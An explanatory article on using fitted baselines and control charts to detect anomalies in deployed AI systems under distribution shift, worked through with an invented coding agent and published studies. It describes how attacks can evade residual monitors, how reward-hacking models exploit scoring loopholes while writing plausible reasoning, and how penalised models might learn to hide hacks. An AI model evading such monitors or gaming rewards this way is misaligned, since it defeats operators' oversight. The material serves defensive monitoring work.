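# Anomaly detection against fitted baselines in deployed AI systems under distribution shift

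## What a baseline relationship is and how distributions shift

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that a system's normal operation did not produce. In a deployed AI system, the observations might be tool calls, answers, response times or scores from a second model, and there are usually too many for anyone to read. In one family of methods, the operator picks two or more quantities that normally move together and fits a rule that predicts one from the others. This rule, called a baseline relationship, gives the value to expect in normal operation, and the operator looks closely at outputs that fall far from it.

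Statisticians were using fitted baselines on freight yards and workforces in the 1950s and 1960s. Such baselines are hard to use on AI systems because inputs, tasks, tools and models keep changing after deployment. Distribution shift is any difference in distribution between the data the operator used to fit the baseline and the data that arrive later. It can make ordinary outputs look anomalous and anomalous outputs look ordinary.

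### A coding agent and its tool calls

The following example is invented. A company runs a coding agent, an AI system that edits software by calling tools: it opens files, searches them, runs tests. For each session the operator records x, the number of files the task names before work starts, and y, the number of tool calls the agent then makes. The operator also has 200 sessions that staff have checked and trust. These are the reference data, the trusted observations behind the baseline. A least-squares fit, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared misses, gives

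y = 6 + 4x

A session takes about six calls regardless of the task, plus four for each named file. The residual is the observed number of calls minus the number the baseline predicts, and in the reference data the residuals have a standard deviation of 5 calls. The number of named files has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. We treat both distributions as normal, which is a simplification because file counts are whole numbers. A session triggers an alarm when it takes at least 15 more calls than predicted, which is three residual standard deviations.

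A simpler alternative is to ignore the files and set a limit on tool calls alone. The mean number of calls is 6 + 4 × 3 = 18. The variance is 4² × 1.5² = 36 from differences in task size plus 5² = 25 from scatter around the line, so the standard deviation is √61, or about 7.8. A limit three standard deviations above the mean is therefore about 41.4 calls.

| Session | Files named | Tool calls | Limit on calls alone (41.4) | Calls the line predicts | Residual | Alarm on the residual (15) |
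|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 38 | no alarm | 18 | +20 | alarm |
| B | 7 | 42 | alarm | 34 | +8 | no alarm |

The agent made 38 calls in session A. About one normal session in 190 has at least that many, mostly because some tasks are big. But this task involved only three files, for which the line predicts 18 calls. The excess of 20 calls is 4 standard deviations of the residual, which normal operation would produce in about three sessions in 100,000.

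Session B is unusual in the size of its task, which involves seven files when the average is three. A task of that size should take about 34 calls. The session used 8 more, which is 1.6 standard deviations above the expected number, and about one normal session in 18 has an excess at least that large. An operator who had only a limit on calls would open session B's log and not session A's.

An anomaly is an output produced by something other than the system's normal operation. In session A, the agent may have followed an instruction that somebody planted in a file, or the three files may just have been very long and badly organised. A large residual is evidence of an anomaly but not proof, so two rates matter for any alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal outputs it flags, and the detection rate is the share of anomalies it flags.

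Each alarm's threshold is three standard deviations above its mean, so each flags about one normal session in 740. Suppose an anomaly adds 20 calls to whatever the agent would otherwise have made. The limit on calls alone flags the session only if the agent would have made more than 21.4 calls anyway, so it detects about 33% of such sessions. The alarm on the residual flags the session unless it would have fallen more than 5 calls below the line, so it detects about 84%. The residual alarm's detection rate is about two and a half times as high at the same false-alarm rate because the line has removed the variation that task size explains.

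The gain depends on how much of the variation in tool calls the number of named files explains. If it explained none, the line would be flat at 18, the residual would have the same standard deviation as the raw count, 7.8, and the two alarms would be identical.

### Control charts, plain and regression-adjusted

The vocabulary for this comes from statistical process control, a branch of statistics developed for industrial quality control. Its main tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s. An inspector plots a measurement over time between limits and investigates when a point falls outside them. Shewhart wanted to separate two sources of variation. Common causes act on the process all the time and together produce its ordinary scatter. Special causes, often called assignable causes, act only sometimes, and an investigator can hope to identify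 and remove them.

In the coding agent, common causes include file length, the number of matches a search returns, and whether a test passes on the first attempt. Together they produce the standard deviation of 5. A planted instruction is a special cause. So is a broken test server that makes the agent retry the same command thirty times, even though there is no attack. The distinction is about where variation comes from, so someone still has to investigate whether it is harmful.

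Practitioners divide the work into two phases. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) describes Phase I, in which the analyst studies the variation in a fixed set of past observations and fits a model to define normal operating conditions. In Phase II, the analyst checks each new observation as it arrives for departures from those conditions. The 200 trusted sessions belong to Phase I, and sessions A and B belong to Phase II.

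The same residual calls for a different response in each phase. In Phase I, a session 20 calls above the line casts doubt on the reference data, because the checkers may have missed something and the session may not belong in the data that define what is normal. In Phase II, the baseline is already in place, so the session itself is in question. Zwetsloot and colleagues complain that researchers give Phase II most of their attention, although most of the learning about a process happens in Phase I. They also add a phase before Phase I for choosing and checking the measurements, and another after Phase II for maintaining the model in use.

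An ordinary control chart has a flat centre line, which works well for a machine that should fill every box to the same weight but poorly for a process whose right value depends on how much work came in. A regression control chart uses a fitted line instead, with limits parallel to it. In *A Regression Control Chart for Costs*, Mansfield and Wein (1958) used a multiple regression equation, one with several predictors, to build a cost chart for the managers of a freight yard. They wrote that the idea was not new but that published examples were hard to find.

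In 1969 Mandel combined linear regression with control chart theory to control man-hours, which were highly correlated with a varying workload. The coding agent's chart is nearly the same, with named files in place of workload and tool calls in place of man-hours. The technique seems to have stayed somewhat obscure, since *Regression control chart for two related variables*, subtitled "a forgotten lesson", was still introducing it to readers in 2017 (Hayati, 2017).

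In the early 1990s, Hawkins extended the idea to processes with many related measurements. Separate charts for each measurement are easy to interpret, but they can be much less powerful when the measurements are correlated. The most powerful combined statistics give a signal without indicating its cause. Hawkins therefore regressed each variable on all the others and charted the residuals. He found this particularly effective when only one variable was likely to shift.

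Hauck (1997), in *Extensions to Regression Adjustment Techniques in Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, reproduces plots of two measurements that both stay within their limits when charted separately. When the same measurements are plotted against each other, one record clearly breaks their usual relationship, as session A does. Hauck also shows how false alarms become more frequent as an operator adds separate charts, each with limits at three standard deviations. A false alarm comes about every 370 records with one variable, every 20 records with 20 variables, and every second record with 200.

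Such charts cannot detect every upset. Hauck uses the statistician George Runger's terms to distinguish a "model-void" upset, which breaks the relationship between the variables, from a "model-fixed" upset, which moves the variables but leaves their relationship intact. Regression adjustment has shown promise where the analyst expects the relationship to break. Suppose an intruder submits a task that names 12 files and has the agent copy secrets out of them in 54 calls. The line predicts exactly 54 calls for 12 files, so the residual is zero and triggers no alarm. To catch this, the operator would need a limit on the number of files or a different measurement.

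### Covariate, concept and prevalence shift

A fitted line describes the period its data came from and may not hold later. Jensen, Hui and Ghare (1980) made this point in *Monitoring an Input-Output Model for Production. I. The Control Charts*, about a model that predicted a factory's output from machine-hours, raw materials and labour. Engineers often establish such a model in a small pilot plant, under close scrutiny, and it may or may not apply once the process has gone on line or seen extensive use. Machines wear and morale declines, so the coefficients change. The form of the model can also change when something that was constant in the pilot plant, such as line voltage or the purity of a supplier's materials, begins to fluctuate. Similarly, a line fitted to the coding agent's 200 trusted sessions may or may not apply to later sessions.

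Later data can differ in either or both of two distributions. P(x) is the distribution of the number of named files, and P(y|x) is the distribution of tool calls among sessions that name a given number of files.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a team that used the agent for small repairs starts giving it large code reorganisations, and the average number of files named in a task rises from three to six. Each file still takes about four calls. The agent makes many more calls than before, but the fitted line still describes them if it was already accurate for large tasks.

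Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the relationship between x and y. For example, the operator installs a new file-reading tool that returns long files in pieces, and each named file now takes six calls on average instead of four. The tasks are the same as last month, but the fitted line now predicts too few calls. Jensen and colleagues kept separate charts for a model's form, its coefficients and its variability, and a change in any of the three counts as concept shift. If the calls per file stayed at four but the scatter around the line doubled, the baseline would still be right on average, but the alarm at 15 calls would flag far more normal sessions than the operator planned for.

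Prevalence shift concerns a different variable, the session's class (normal or anomalous). The share of sessions in each class changes, while each class looks the same as before. For example, planted instructions might hijack one session in 1,000 until somebody publishes a working recipe, and one in 100 afterwards. A given alarm is then more likely to be real because hijacked sessions are more common.

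These definitions follow, with one change, those of Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), who tried to standardize the terminology in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* because researchers were using the same name for different kinds of shift and different names for the same kind. Most of the definitions of covariate shift they collected keep P(y|x) fixed or don't specify whether it changes, but in one P(y|x) does change, which others call concept shift. Concept shift is more often called "concept drift", and they call prevalence shift "prior probability shift".

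Their scheme also depends on the direction of causation. They define covariate shift only for problems where the input determines the outcome, and prior probability shift only for problems where the class determines the measurements, as a disease determines its symptoms. Both directions occur in the coding agent, where the number of calls depends partly on the size of the task and partly on whether somebody has hijacked the session.

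The one change is to use "concept shift" for any change in the relationship P(y|x), whether or not the inputs also change, because this is more useful for monitoring. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the input distribution, P(x), stays the same. They classify simultaneous changes in P(x) and P(y|x) separately, and describe them as rarer and, when they wrote, impossible to solve. The claim of rarity looks doubtful for a coding agent. A better model may need fewer calls per file and also lead users to give it bigger tasks, so that both distributions change in the same week.

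Shift can also occur without time passing. Moreno-Torres and colleagues name two main causes of shift: a changing environment and sample selection bias, which is a flaw in data collection. If staff found short sessions easier to check, the 200 trusted sessions contain too many small tasks, and the deployment data differ from them on the first day.

### One odd session or a changed population

Unlike an anomaly, which is a property of a single output, a distribution shift is a property of the whole population of outputs, so a single session is not enough to establish it. The two also appear differently in the residuals.

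Suppose a change adds 4 calls to every session of the coding agent. That is less than one standard deviation, so it would not stand out in a single log, and the alarm at 15 calls has about an even chance of never going off over 50 sessions. But the average residual of 50 normal sessions has a standard deviation of only 5/√50, or about 0.7, so an average of 4 is overwhelming evidence that something has changed. A single extreme session, however, may not show up in the average. A session 30 calls above the line is six standard deviations out and sets off the alarm, but it raises the average of 50 sessions by only 0.6, which is within ordinary variation.

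Zwetsloot and colleagues report that the Shewhart control chart, which tests each point separately, works best for large shifts and isolated outliers, while charts that combine evidence from many points are quicker to detect small and moderate shifts that last. They recommend running both kinds.

An operator can't tell from either trace whether anything is wrong. An increase of 4 calls in every session could come from the new file-reading tool, in which case the operator should refit the line. It could also come from a compromised software package that makes the agent send a few files to a stranger each time it runs. Every session would then be an anomaly, and refitting the line would make the theft part of the baseline.

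## Choosing which quantities to relate

Many pairs of measurements from an AI system are correlated, and most of them would make poor baselines. A pair is worth fitting if it passes five tests:

- The two quantities move together closely in normal operation.
- The anomaly the operator is looking for breaks the relationship.
- The anomaly can't move the predictor as well.
- The relationship holds across the shifts the operator expects.
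- The operator measures both quantities the same way throughout.

### How much a tight relationship gains

The correlation r between x and y determines how far a straight line can narrow the scatter. A least-squares line splits the variance of y into the variance of the predictions and the variance of the residuals, and the two add up exactly. The slope of the line is r × (SD of y) / (SD of x), so the predictions have a variance of r² × (variance of y). The residuals have the rest, which is (1 − r²) × (variance of y). Taking the square root gives

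residual SD = SD of y × √(1 − r²)

For the invented coding agent, the variance of tool calls is 61 and the fitted line accounts for 36 of it, so r² = 36/61 = 0.59 and r = 0.77. The residual standard deviation is the standard deviation of tool calls, 7.8, multiplied by √(1 − 0.59) = 0.64, which gives 5.0.

A weakly correlated predictor helps very little. The table below shows the effect of using a better or worse predictor than the number of named files, with the standard deviation of tool calls kept at 7.8. As before, the alarm threshold is three residual standard deviations above the fitted line, and the anomaly adds 20 calls.

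| Correlation | Residual SD | Alarm threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 23.4 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 22.4 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 20.3 | 48% |
| 0.77 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 99.8% |

With 200 sessions, a correlation of 0.3 would pass any ordinary significance test but raise the detection rate by only about five percentage points. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) provides a real example, comparing the accuracy of 50 instances of a radar-image classifier with the share of data that looked familiar in each one's internal representation. The correlation was significant on only one of four datasets, where it was at most 0.36. By the formula, fitting a line to those points would reduce the scatter by 7%.

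Correlation also depends on how much x varies. If the coding agent's tasks varied half as much in size, with a standard deviation of 0.75 files, the line and the scatter of 5 calls around it would be unchanged. But the variance of tool calls would fall to 9 + 25 = 34, and the correlation would drop from 0.77 to 0.51. The alarm at 15 calls would work as before. Correlation is therefore a fair way to compare predictors on the same data, but across different data the operator should compare the residual standard deviation with the size of the anomaly.

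### What the anomaly can reach

Even a tight relationship between two quantities can't reveal an anomaly that leaves it intact. For example, the time an agent takes to write is nearly proportional to the number of words it writes, and this remains true when a hijacked agent writes twice as much. The operator therefore needs some idea of what the anomaly would change before choosing which quantities to relate.

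The number of named files is a good predictor partly because the operator records it before the agent starts work, so an instruction planted in a file can't change it. The number of files the agent opens would probably predict tool calls better, but a planted instruction to search ten more files for passwords would raise both that number and the predicted number of tool calls. The predictors that fit y most closely often come from the same run, because the same causes act on both, and the anomaly may be one of those causes. An operator may have to accept a looser fit to get a predictor the anomaly can't affect. Somebody who controls the task can still set that predictor, as the intruder with the 12-file task did.

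The choice of quantities also depends on which shifts the operator expects. If the agent serves several teams or runs on several models, the operator can fit a separate line for each. If the lines differ a lot, the pooled relationship is likely to break when the mix of teams or models changes.

Consistent measurement is easy to lose. If an update to the logging software starts counting automatic retries as tool calls, every residual rises even though the agent's behavior has not changed.

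### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

A well-studied relationship in machine learning links a model's accuracy on data from the same source as its training data to its accuracy on data from a changed source. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line, which gave the phenomenon its name, accuracy-on-the-line. Each point in these plots is a model, whereas each point in the coding agent's baseline is a session.

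Accuracies fall closest to a straight line when plotted on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which that share of a normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Probits have no upper limit, whereas the 100% limit on accuracy bends any straight line near the top.

Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of variation the line accounts for. R² was 0.997 across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a re-creation called CIFAR-10.2. It was 0.996 for the much larger ImageNet set and its re-creation, and 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

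The line usually lies below y = x, so models lose a predictable amount of accuracy on the shifted data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1, another re-creation. For a model with 95% accuracy on the original, which is a probit of 1.645, the line predicts 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.169 on the new set, or about 88%. If the model scores far below 88%, it has lost more accuracy than the shift explains, which can be a sign that its training data contained test answers (benchmark contamination).

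Like any correlation, these R² values call for caution, because the models range from poor to excellent and that spread raises R². An operator comparing several good models has a much narrower range of x, so the remaining error in percentage points matters more.

#### Agreement as a substitute for labels

Measuring accuracy on new data requires labels, which an operator often lacks after deployment. Baek and colleagues replaced accuracy with agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. They found that when accuracy on the new data is linearly related to accuracy on the original data, agreement between pairs of neural networks is too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. They called this agreement-on-the-line.

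To use it, the operator collects several models and measures how often each pair agrees on the familiar data and on the new data. The operator fits a line to these rates on the probit scale, then uses it in place of the accuracy line to predict each model's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on the familiar data. Baek and colleagues also developed a version that uses the agreement rates on the new data more directly, and the last column shows its average errors.

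| Shifted data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 |
| fMoW (later satellite images) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 |

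Agreement followed a line only loosely on the two datasets where accuracy did too. An operator can therefore check without labels whether the relationship still holds after a shift, which few baselines allow. The check isn't perfect. On CIFAR-10.2 both linear fits are extremely tight, but their slopes differ (0.768 for accuracy and 0.839 for agreement), and the predictions are off by almost four points.

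Later work found that the result depends on how the operator makes the set of models. Companies now commonly train copies of one large pretrained model a little further, which can leave the copies too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make the copies differ: random starting values for the final layer, a different order of training data, and different subsets of the data. Only random starting values reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, the copies agreed too often on the shifted data. For image models on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the average percentage error was about 15% with random starting values, 37% with a different order and 36% with different subsets. For a language model answering questions about Reddit posts, the figures were 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9%.

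#### Where the line fails

The failure is severe on Camelyon17, a tumour-recognition task in which the test slides come from a new hospital that stains and scans them differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The new hospital could therefore predict almost nothing about a model's performance from its accuracy on familiar hospitals alone.

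On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. R² was 0.881 for the pretrained models and 0.536 for the others, whose scatter around their line was still 68% of the original. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports a similar split between ordinary vision models and models trained on images with text. Across both families together, accuracy on familiar data explained none of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-A, one of the shifted test sets. A measure of how serious a model's mistakes are, based on the distance between the true and predicted classes in a hierarchy of categories, was a much better predictor, with an R² above 0.7 on the natural shifts tested. An operator who finds two lines can therefore fit them separately or look for one predictor that puts both groups on the same line.

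Miller and colleagues also worked out a case in which the line must appear. Each of two classes of data has a spherical Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. The shift multiplies the class means by α, moves them in a random direction and multiplies the spread by γ. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the probit accuracy after the shift is close to α/γ times the probit accuracy before it, and gets closer as the number of dimensions grows.

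The line can fail when its assumptions don't hold. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose the direction of the shift. Pretraining data may contain information about that direction, which could put pretrained models above the line. A shift can also change the shape of the clouds, which Miller and colleagues tested by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equal in all directions and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

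In other cases the relationship is a curve. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which a majority group supplied, for example, 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%. Minority accuracy plotted against majority accuracy formed a crescent. The curve was more pronounced when the training data contained a spurious correlation, such as cats photographed mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In some ranges, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. Methods based on agreement between models systematically overestimated accuracy on such data, probably because models that have learned the same shortcut agree on the same mistakes.

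Accuracy on shifted data can even fall as accuracy on familiar data rises, which gives the fitted line a negative slope. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this.

A single fit across all models can hide a change in the direction of a relationship. In a related test, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on familiar inputs with how well detectors built on it recognise unfamiliar ones. Detection is measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal case. The rank correlation was +0.38 for models up to the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 image model (76.19%) and −0.08 for models above it. Most of the weaker models had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy, so a single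 correlation would mix two populations and would not describe either group well. Both correlations are far too weak to support a baseline.

### Reasoning length and difficulty

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Harder problems usually get longer reasoning, so an operator might fit length to difficulty and inspect answers whose reasoning is much shorter than the fit predicts. The operator first has to decide whose difficulty to measure, such as how hard the problem is for people or for the model itself.

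In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on competition mathematics problems at three levels of reasoning effort. The problems had difficulty ratings estimated from the results of secondary school students. The model's chains of thought grew longer as these ratings rose, and this pattern was stronger at higher effort. The model wrote at length on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them easily. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failure.

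That conclusion needs some care, because their averages also show length falling as the model's success rate rises. This may be largely because people and models find some of the same problems hard. But human-rated difficulty still looks like the better predictor for a baseline. The anomaly also can't change that rating, whereas it can change the success rate, since a model that has found the answer key will succeed more often.

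Most tasks in deployment have no human ratings of difficulty, and the number of words in the question is a poor substitute. Its rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.15. A linear probe, a simple predictor fitted to the model's internal activations from before it starts to write, reached 0.83 to 0.87.

Length can also create or reverse a relationship between two other quantities. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, followed the internal state of language models as they worked through 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. They measured the directness of each path by dividing the distance between its start and end by the total distance travelled. Harder problems appeared to have less direct paths, but they also produce longer outputs, and longer paths are less direct for mechanical reasons. After they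 fitted directness to the logarithm of length and kept the residuals, harder problems had more direct paths in all three subjects.

In programming, the median corrected correlation between directness and difficulty was +0.41 for models trained to reason and −0.04 for comparable models without that training. If an operator had fitted raw directness to difficulty, the baseline would have mostly reflected answer length and would fail as soon as a new model wrote shorter answers.

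### How a comparison condition reversed a ranking

A comparison can depend heavily on measuring everything the same way. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model reasons through a problem when nobody has asked it to. They gave it each question under three prompts: one asking for step-by-step reasoning, one asking for the answer alone, and a neutral one containing only the task. Under each prompt they measured the same six features of the model's behaviour, including how uncertain it was about each next word and whether it gave the same answer to a paraphrase of the question. Their score is the neutral behaviour's distance from the answer-only behaviour minus its distance from the step-by-step behaviour, so a positive score means that the neutral behaviour looks more like reasoning.

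The score should be higher for GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, than for questions such as 8 × 6. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, doesn't follow instructions to answer directly. In a separate test on GSM8K, it wrote an average of 575 tokens (word fragments) after being told not to reason. Singh and colleagues therefore inserted a short finished thought at the start of the answer-only responses, which closed the reasoning block before the model could write in it. The remaining choice was whether to insert the thought under the neutral prompt too.

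| Neutral condition | GSM8K | Single-step arithmetic | Factual lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning block left open | +1.018 | +2.146 | +2.132 |
| Reasoning block closed | +2.372 | +1.174 | +1.903 |

The model's template opens a reasoning block for every question, so the neutral and answer-only conditions differed in format as well as instruction. With the block open, trivial arithmetic scored twice as high as GSM8K. Closing the block in both conditions restored the expected order, with GSM8K scoring higher.

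Even then, factual lookup scored nearly as high as GSM8K. Much of this came from output length. After Singh and colleagues fitted each feature to length and used the residuals, GSM8K scored +1.87, arithmetic +0.39 and factual lookup +0.13. Neither of the last two differed significantly from zero. Each score comes from 50 questions. If reasoning itself makes an output longer, however, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of reasoning. This problem applies equally to the work on internal paths. Singh and colleagues describe the result as consistent with hidden reasoning but not proof of it.

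### Reward and reasoning effort

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model may find the answer in its instructions and then write plausible reasoning that leads to it. A second model that reads this chain of thought would find nothing wrong. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) instead relates reward to effort, because reward normally takes effort and a shortcut breaks that relationship by giving the reward without it.

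The length of the chain of thought is a poor measure of effort because a model can pad its working. In experiments with the TRACE method, length changed in similar ways in models that hacked and models that didn't. TRACE instead measures how early the working becomes sufficient to earn the reward. It cuts the chain of thought at several percentages of its length and makes the model answer immediately at each cut. For mathematics, it samples five answers per cut and averages their rewards. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of working. An honest solution has a low score because it earns little reward until near the end, while a model that had the answer from the start has a high score because it earns the reward at every cut, however much it goes on to write.

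The baseline is the average TRACE score of the same model before reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it might learn to hack. Wang and colleagues assume that this earlier model doesn't hack, and take its score to represent normal effort on the easiest problems. A later response counts as hacking if it scores above this baseline, meaning it took less effort. This is closer to a control chart with a flat centre line than to a regression, because the expected score doesn't change with problem difficulty.

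The researchers tested TRACE on loopholes they had built. In mathematics, they disguised the correct answer as a problem number or made the scorer accept any negative number. In programming, they put a solution in the prompt or rewarded any program that contained the word "else". To label the hacks, they changed or removed the loophole and checked whether the answer still succeeded.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, where precision is the share of flagged outputs that are anomalies. When the same model faced problems with and without a planted answer, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0 in mathematics, against about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model reading the chain of thought. In programming, the figures were about 0.6 and below 0.1, respectively. When only part of the training data contained a loophole, TRACE's F1 still rose above 0.8 in mathematics. Grouping responses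 by their TRACE scores also helped another language model identify the problem-number loophole without being told what to look for.

These results are strong, but they come from simple loopholes and models much smaller than the largest monitor. TRACE also needs tasks that require substantial reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, a model can guess early without cheating. Under one programming loophole, the smallest model learned to skip its chain of thought, so there was no reasoning to cut short.

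The baseline also has weaknesses. If the earlier model already hacks on some problems, its average score is too high and later hacks are harder to detect. Training may also teach a model to keep writing after it has found the answer. That raises the score of honest responses, so this concept shift would look like widespread cheating. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the earlier and later models on problems known to have no loopholes and adjusting the threshold, but they leave this for future work.

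Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach the model to produce hacks with low scores, in which the shortcut works only after the full chain of thought. The anomaly would then no longer break the relationship.

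## Collecting reference data and fitting the relationship

Before fitting a line, the operator has to decide which sessions count as normal by choosing a period and a population. For the coding agent, this might be every session in March that ran on one version of the model, with one system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and one set of tools. The period has to be long enough to include the usual variety of work but short enough that the agent doesn't change. Staff then check a random sample of these sessions, so that the reference data don't overrepresent the ones that are quickest to check.

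Next, the operator removes records with known faults. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention a gait study that had to discard sensor readings taken when workers were not walking, and a vibration study that had to separate normal running from maintenance. For the coding agent, the operator removes automated test runs, sessions that users cancelled halfway, and all records from the afternoon when the test server was down. Each removal needs a cause the operator can name. Dropping sessions just because they took many calls would make the agent look more regular than it is.

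A stable period for collecting reference data can be hard to find. In *Scalings and Plasma Profile Parameterisation of ASDEX High Density Ohmic Discharges*, Mc Carthy, Riedel and colleagues (2018) fitted relationships to data from a German fusion experiment. One dataset covered six months but included only days when the vacuum vessel was in a nominally normal state. Between those days, the machine had run with carbonised walls and with helium, and had stood open for several weeks. They had no data on the after-effects, so they expected larger errors. For two of three estimates of the plasma's energy, the typical error was larger than in a dataset from a single week (6% against 4%, and 5% against 3%). For the third, it was 4% in both.

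Finally, the operator holds back some trusted sessions as calibration data. A fitted line is slightly closer to the sessions used to fit it than to new ones, so the residuals from those sessions understate the scatter. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise fitting the model on the first part of the data and setting the limits from residuals on the part that follows. The coding agent's line uses all 200 trusted sessions, so the operator would have to check more sessions to set a threshold this way. The number needed depends on the false-alarm rate the operator wants.

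### Least squares, prediction error and leverage

With x̄ and ȳ as the means of x and y, the least-squares line has

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

intercept = ȳ − slope × x̄

The residual standard deviation is s = √(Σ residual² / (n − 2)), where n is the number of sessions. The divisor is n − 2 because the fit estimates two parameters from the same data.

A new session can miss the line because sessions vary and because the line itself is only an estimate. The standard error for predicting a new session with x₀ files includes both:

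s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of single sessions, 1/n for the uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for the uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the further x₀ is from the mean. For the coding agent, Σ(x − x̄)² is 199 × 1.5², or about 448. The standard error is 5 × √1.005 = 5.0 calls at 3 files and 5 × √(1 + 0.005 + 81/448) = 5.4 calls at 12 files.

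The increase of 0.4 calls for a task four times the average size accounts only for estimation error. The formula assumes that the true relationship is a straight line up to 12 files, but the 200 sessions probably include no task with more than eight. If the agent starts rereading files on big tasks and needs 80 calls for 12 files, the formula still gives 54 calls with a standard error of 5.4. This mistake does little harm until a shift brings many large tasks.

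Leverage measures how strongly a session's call count in the reference data affects the fitted line at that session's file count. It equals 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)². A session with three files has a leverage of 0.005, so 100 extra calls in it would raise the line there by half a call. If one of the 200 sessions named 12 files, its leverage would be about 0.16, and 100 extra calls in it would raise the line there by about 16 calls.

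A high-leverage point can improve the fit or distort it. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) distinguishes good leverage points, which have an unusual x but follow the pattern of the majority, from bad ones, which have an unusual x and don't follow it. A point with an ordinary x that lies far from the line, like session A, is a vertical outlier. The intruder's session with 12 files and 54 calls would be a good leverage point and would make the line more accurate, even though the session was an attack.

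### Checking the residuals

The operator then plots the residuals against the predicted number of calls, against time, and by user and team. If the line fits well, the points form a band of constant width with no visible pattern.

The first problem is a spread that grows with the prediction. If the standard deviation were always 28% of the predicted number of calls, it would be 5 at 18 calls but 15 at 54 calls, the prediction for a 12-file session. An alarm set 15 calls above the prediction would then flag 16% of normal 12-file sessions. One remedy is to fit the logarithm of y, so that a residual represents a ratio instead of a difference. Mc Carthy and colleagues did this, which is why their errors are percentages. However, taking logarithms can turn a straight-line relationship into a curve, and it shrinks large values the most. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn against transforming data to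 make them look normally distributed before checking for outliers, because the transformation can hide informative ones.

Weighted least squares keeps the original units. It divides each squared residual by the variance expected at that prediction, so noisy large tasks count for less, and the margin between the prediction and the alarm threshold grows with the prediction. Quantile regression fits a line that a chosen share of sessions, such as 99%, fall below, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the scatter. But with 200 sessions, only about two would lie above a 99% line, so its position would be very uncertain.

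Curvature shows up as residuals that are mostly positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle, or the reverse. The operator can add a term in x² or fit a smooth curve, but neither helps much for tasks larger than any in the data.

Groups that follow different lines are harder to see in a pooled plot. If one team gives the agent small tasks in a tidy codebase and another gives it large tasks in a messy one, the pooled line will be steeper than either team's line. Mc Carthy and colleagues analysed their two datasets separately because the datasets came from different operating conditions, and pooling them would have hidden weak effects behind artificial ones.

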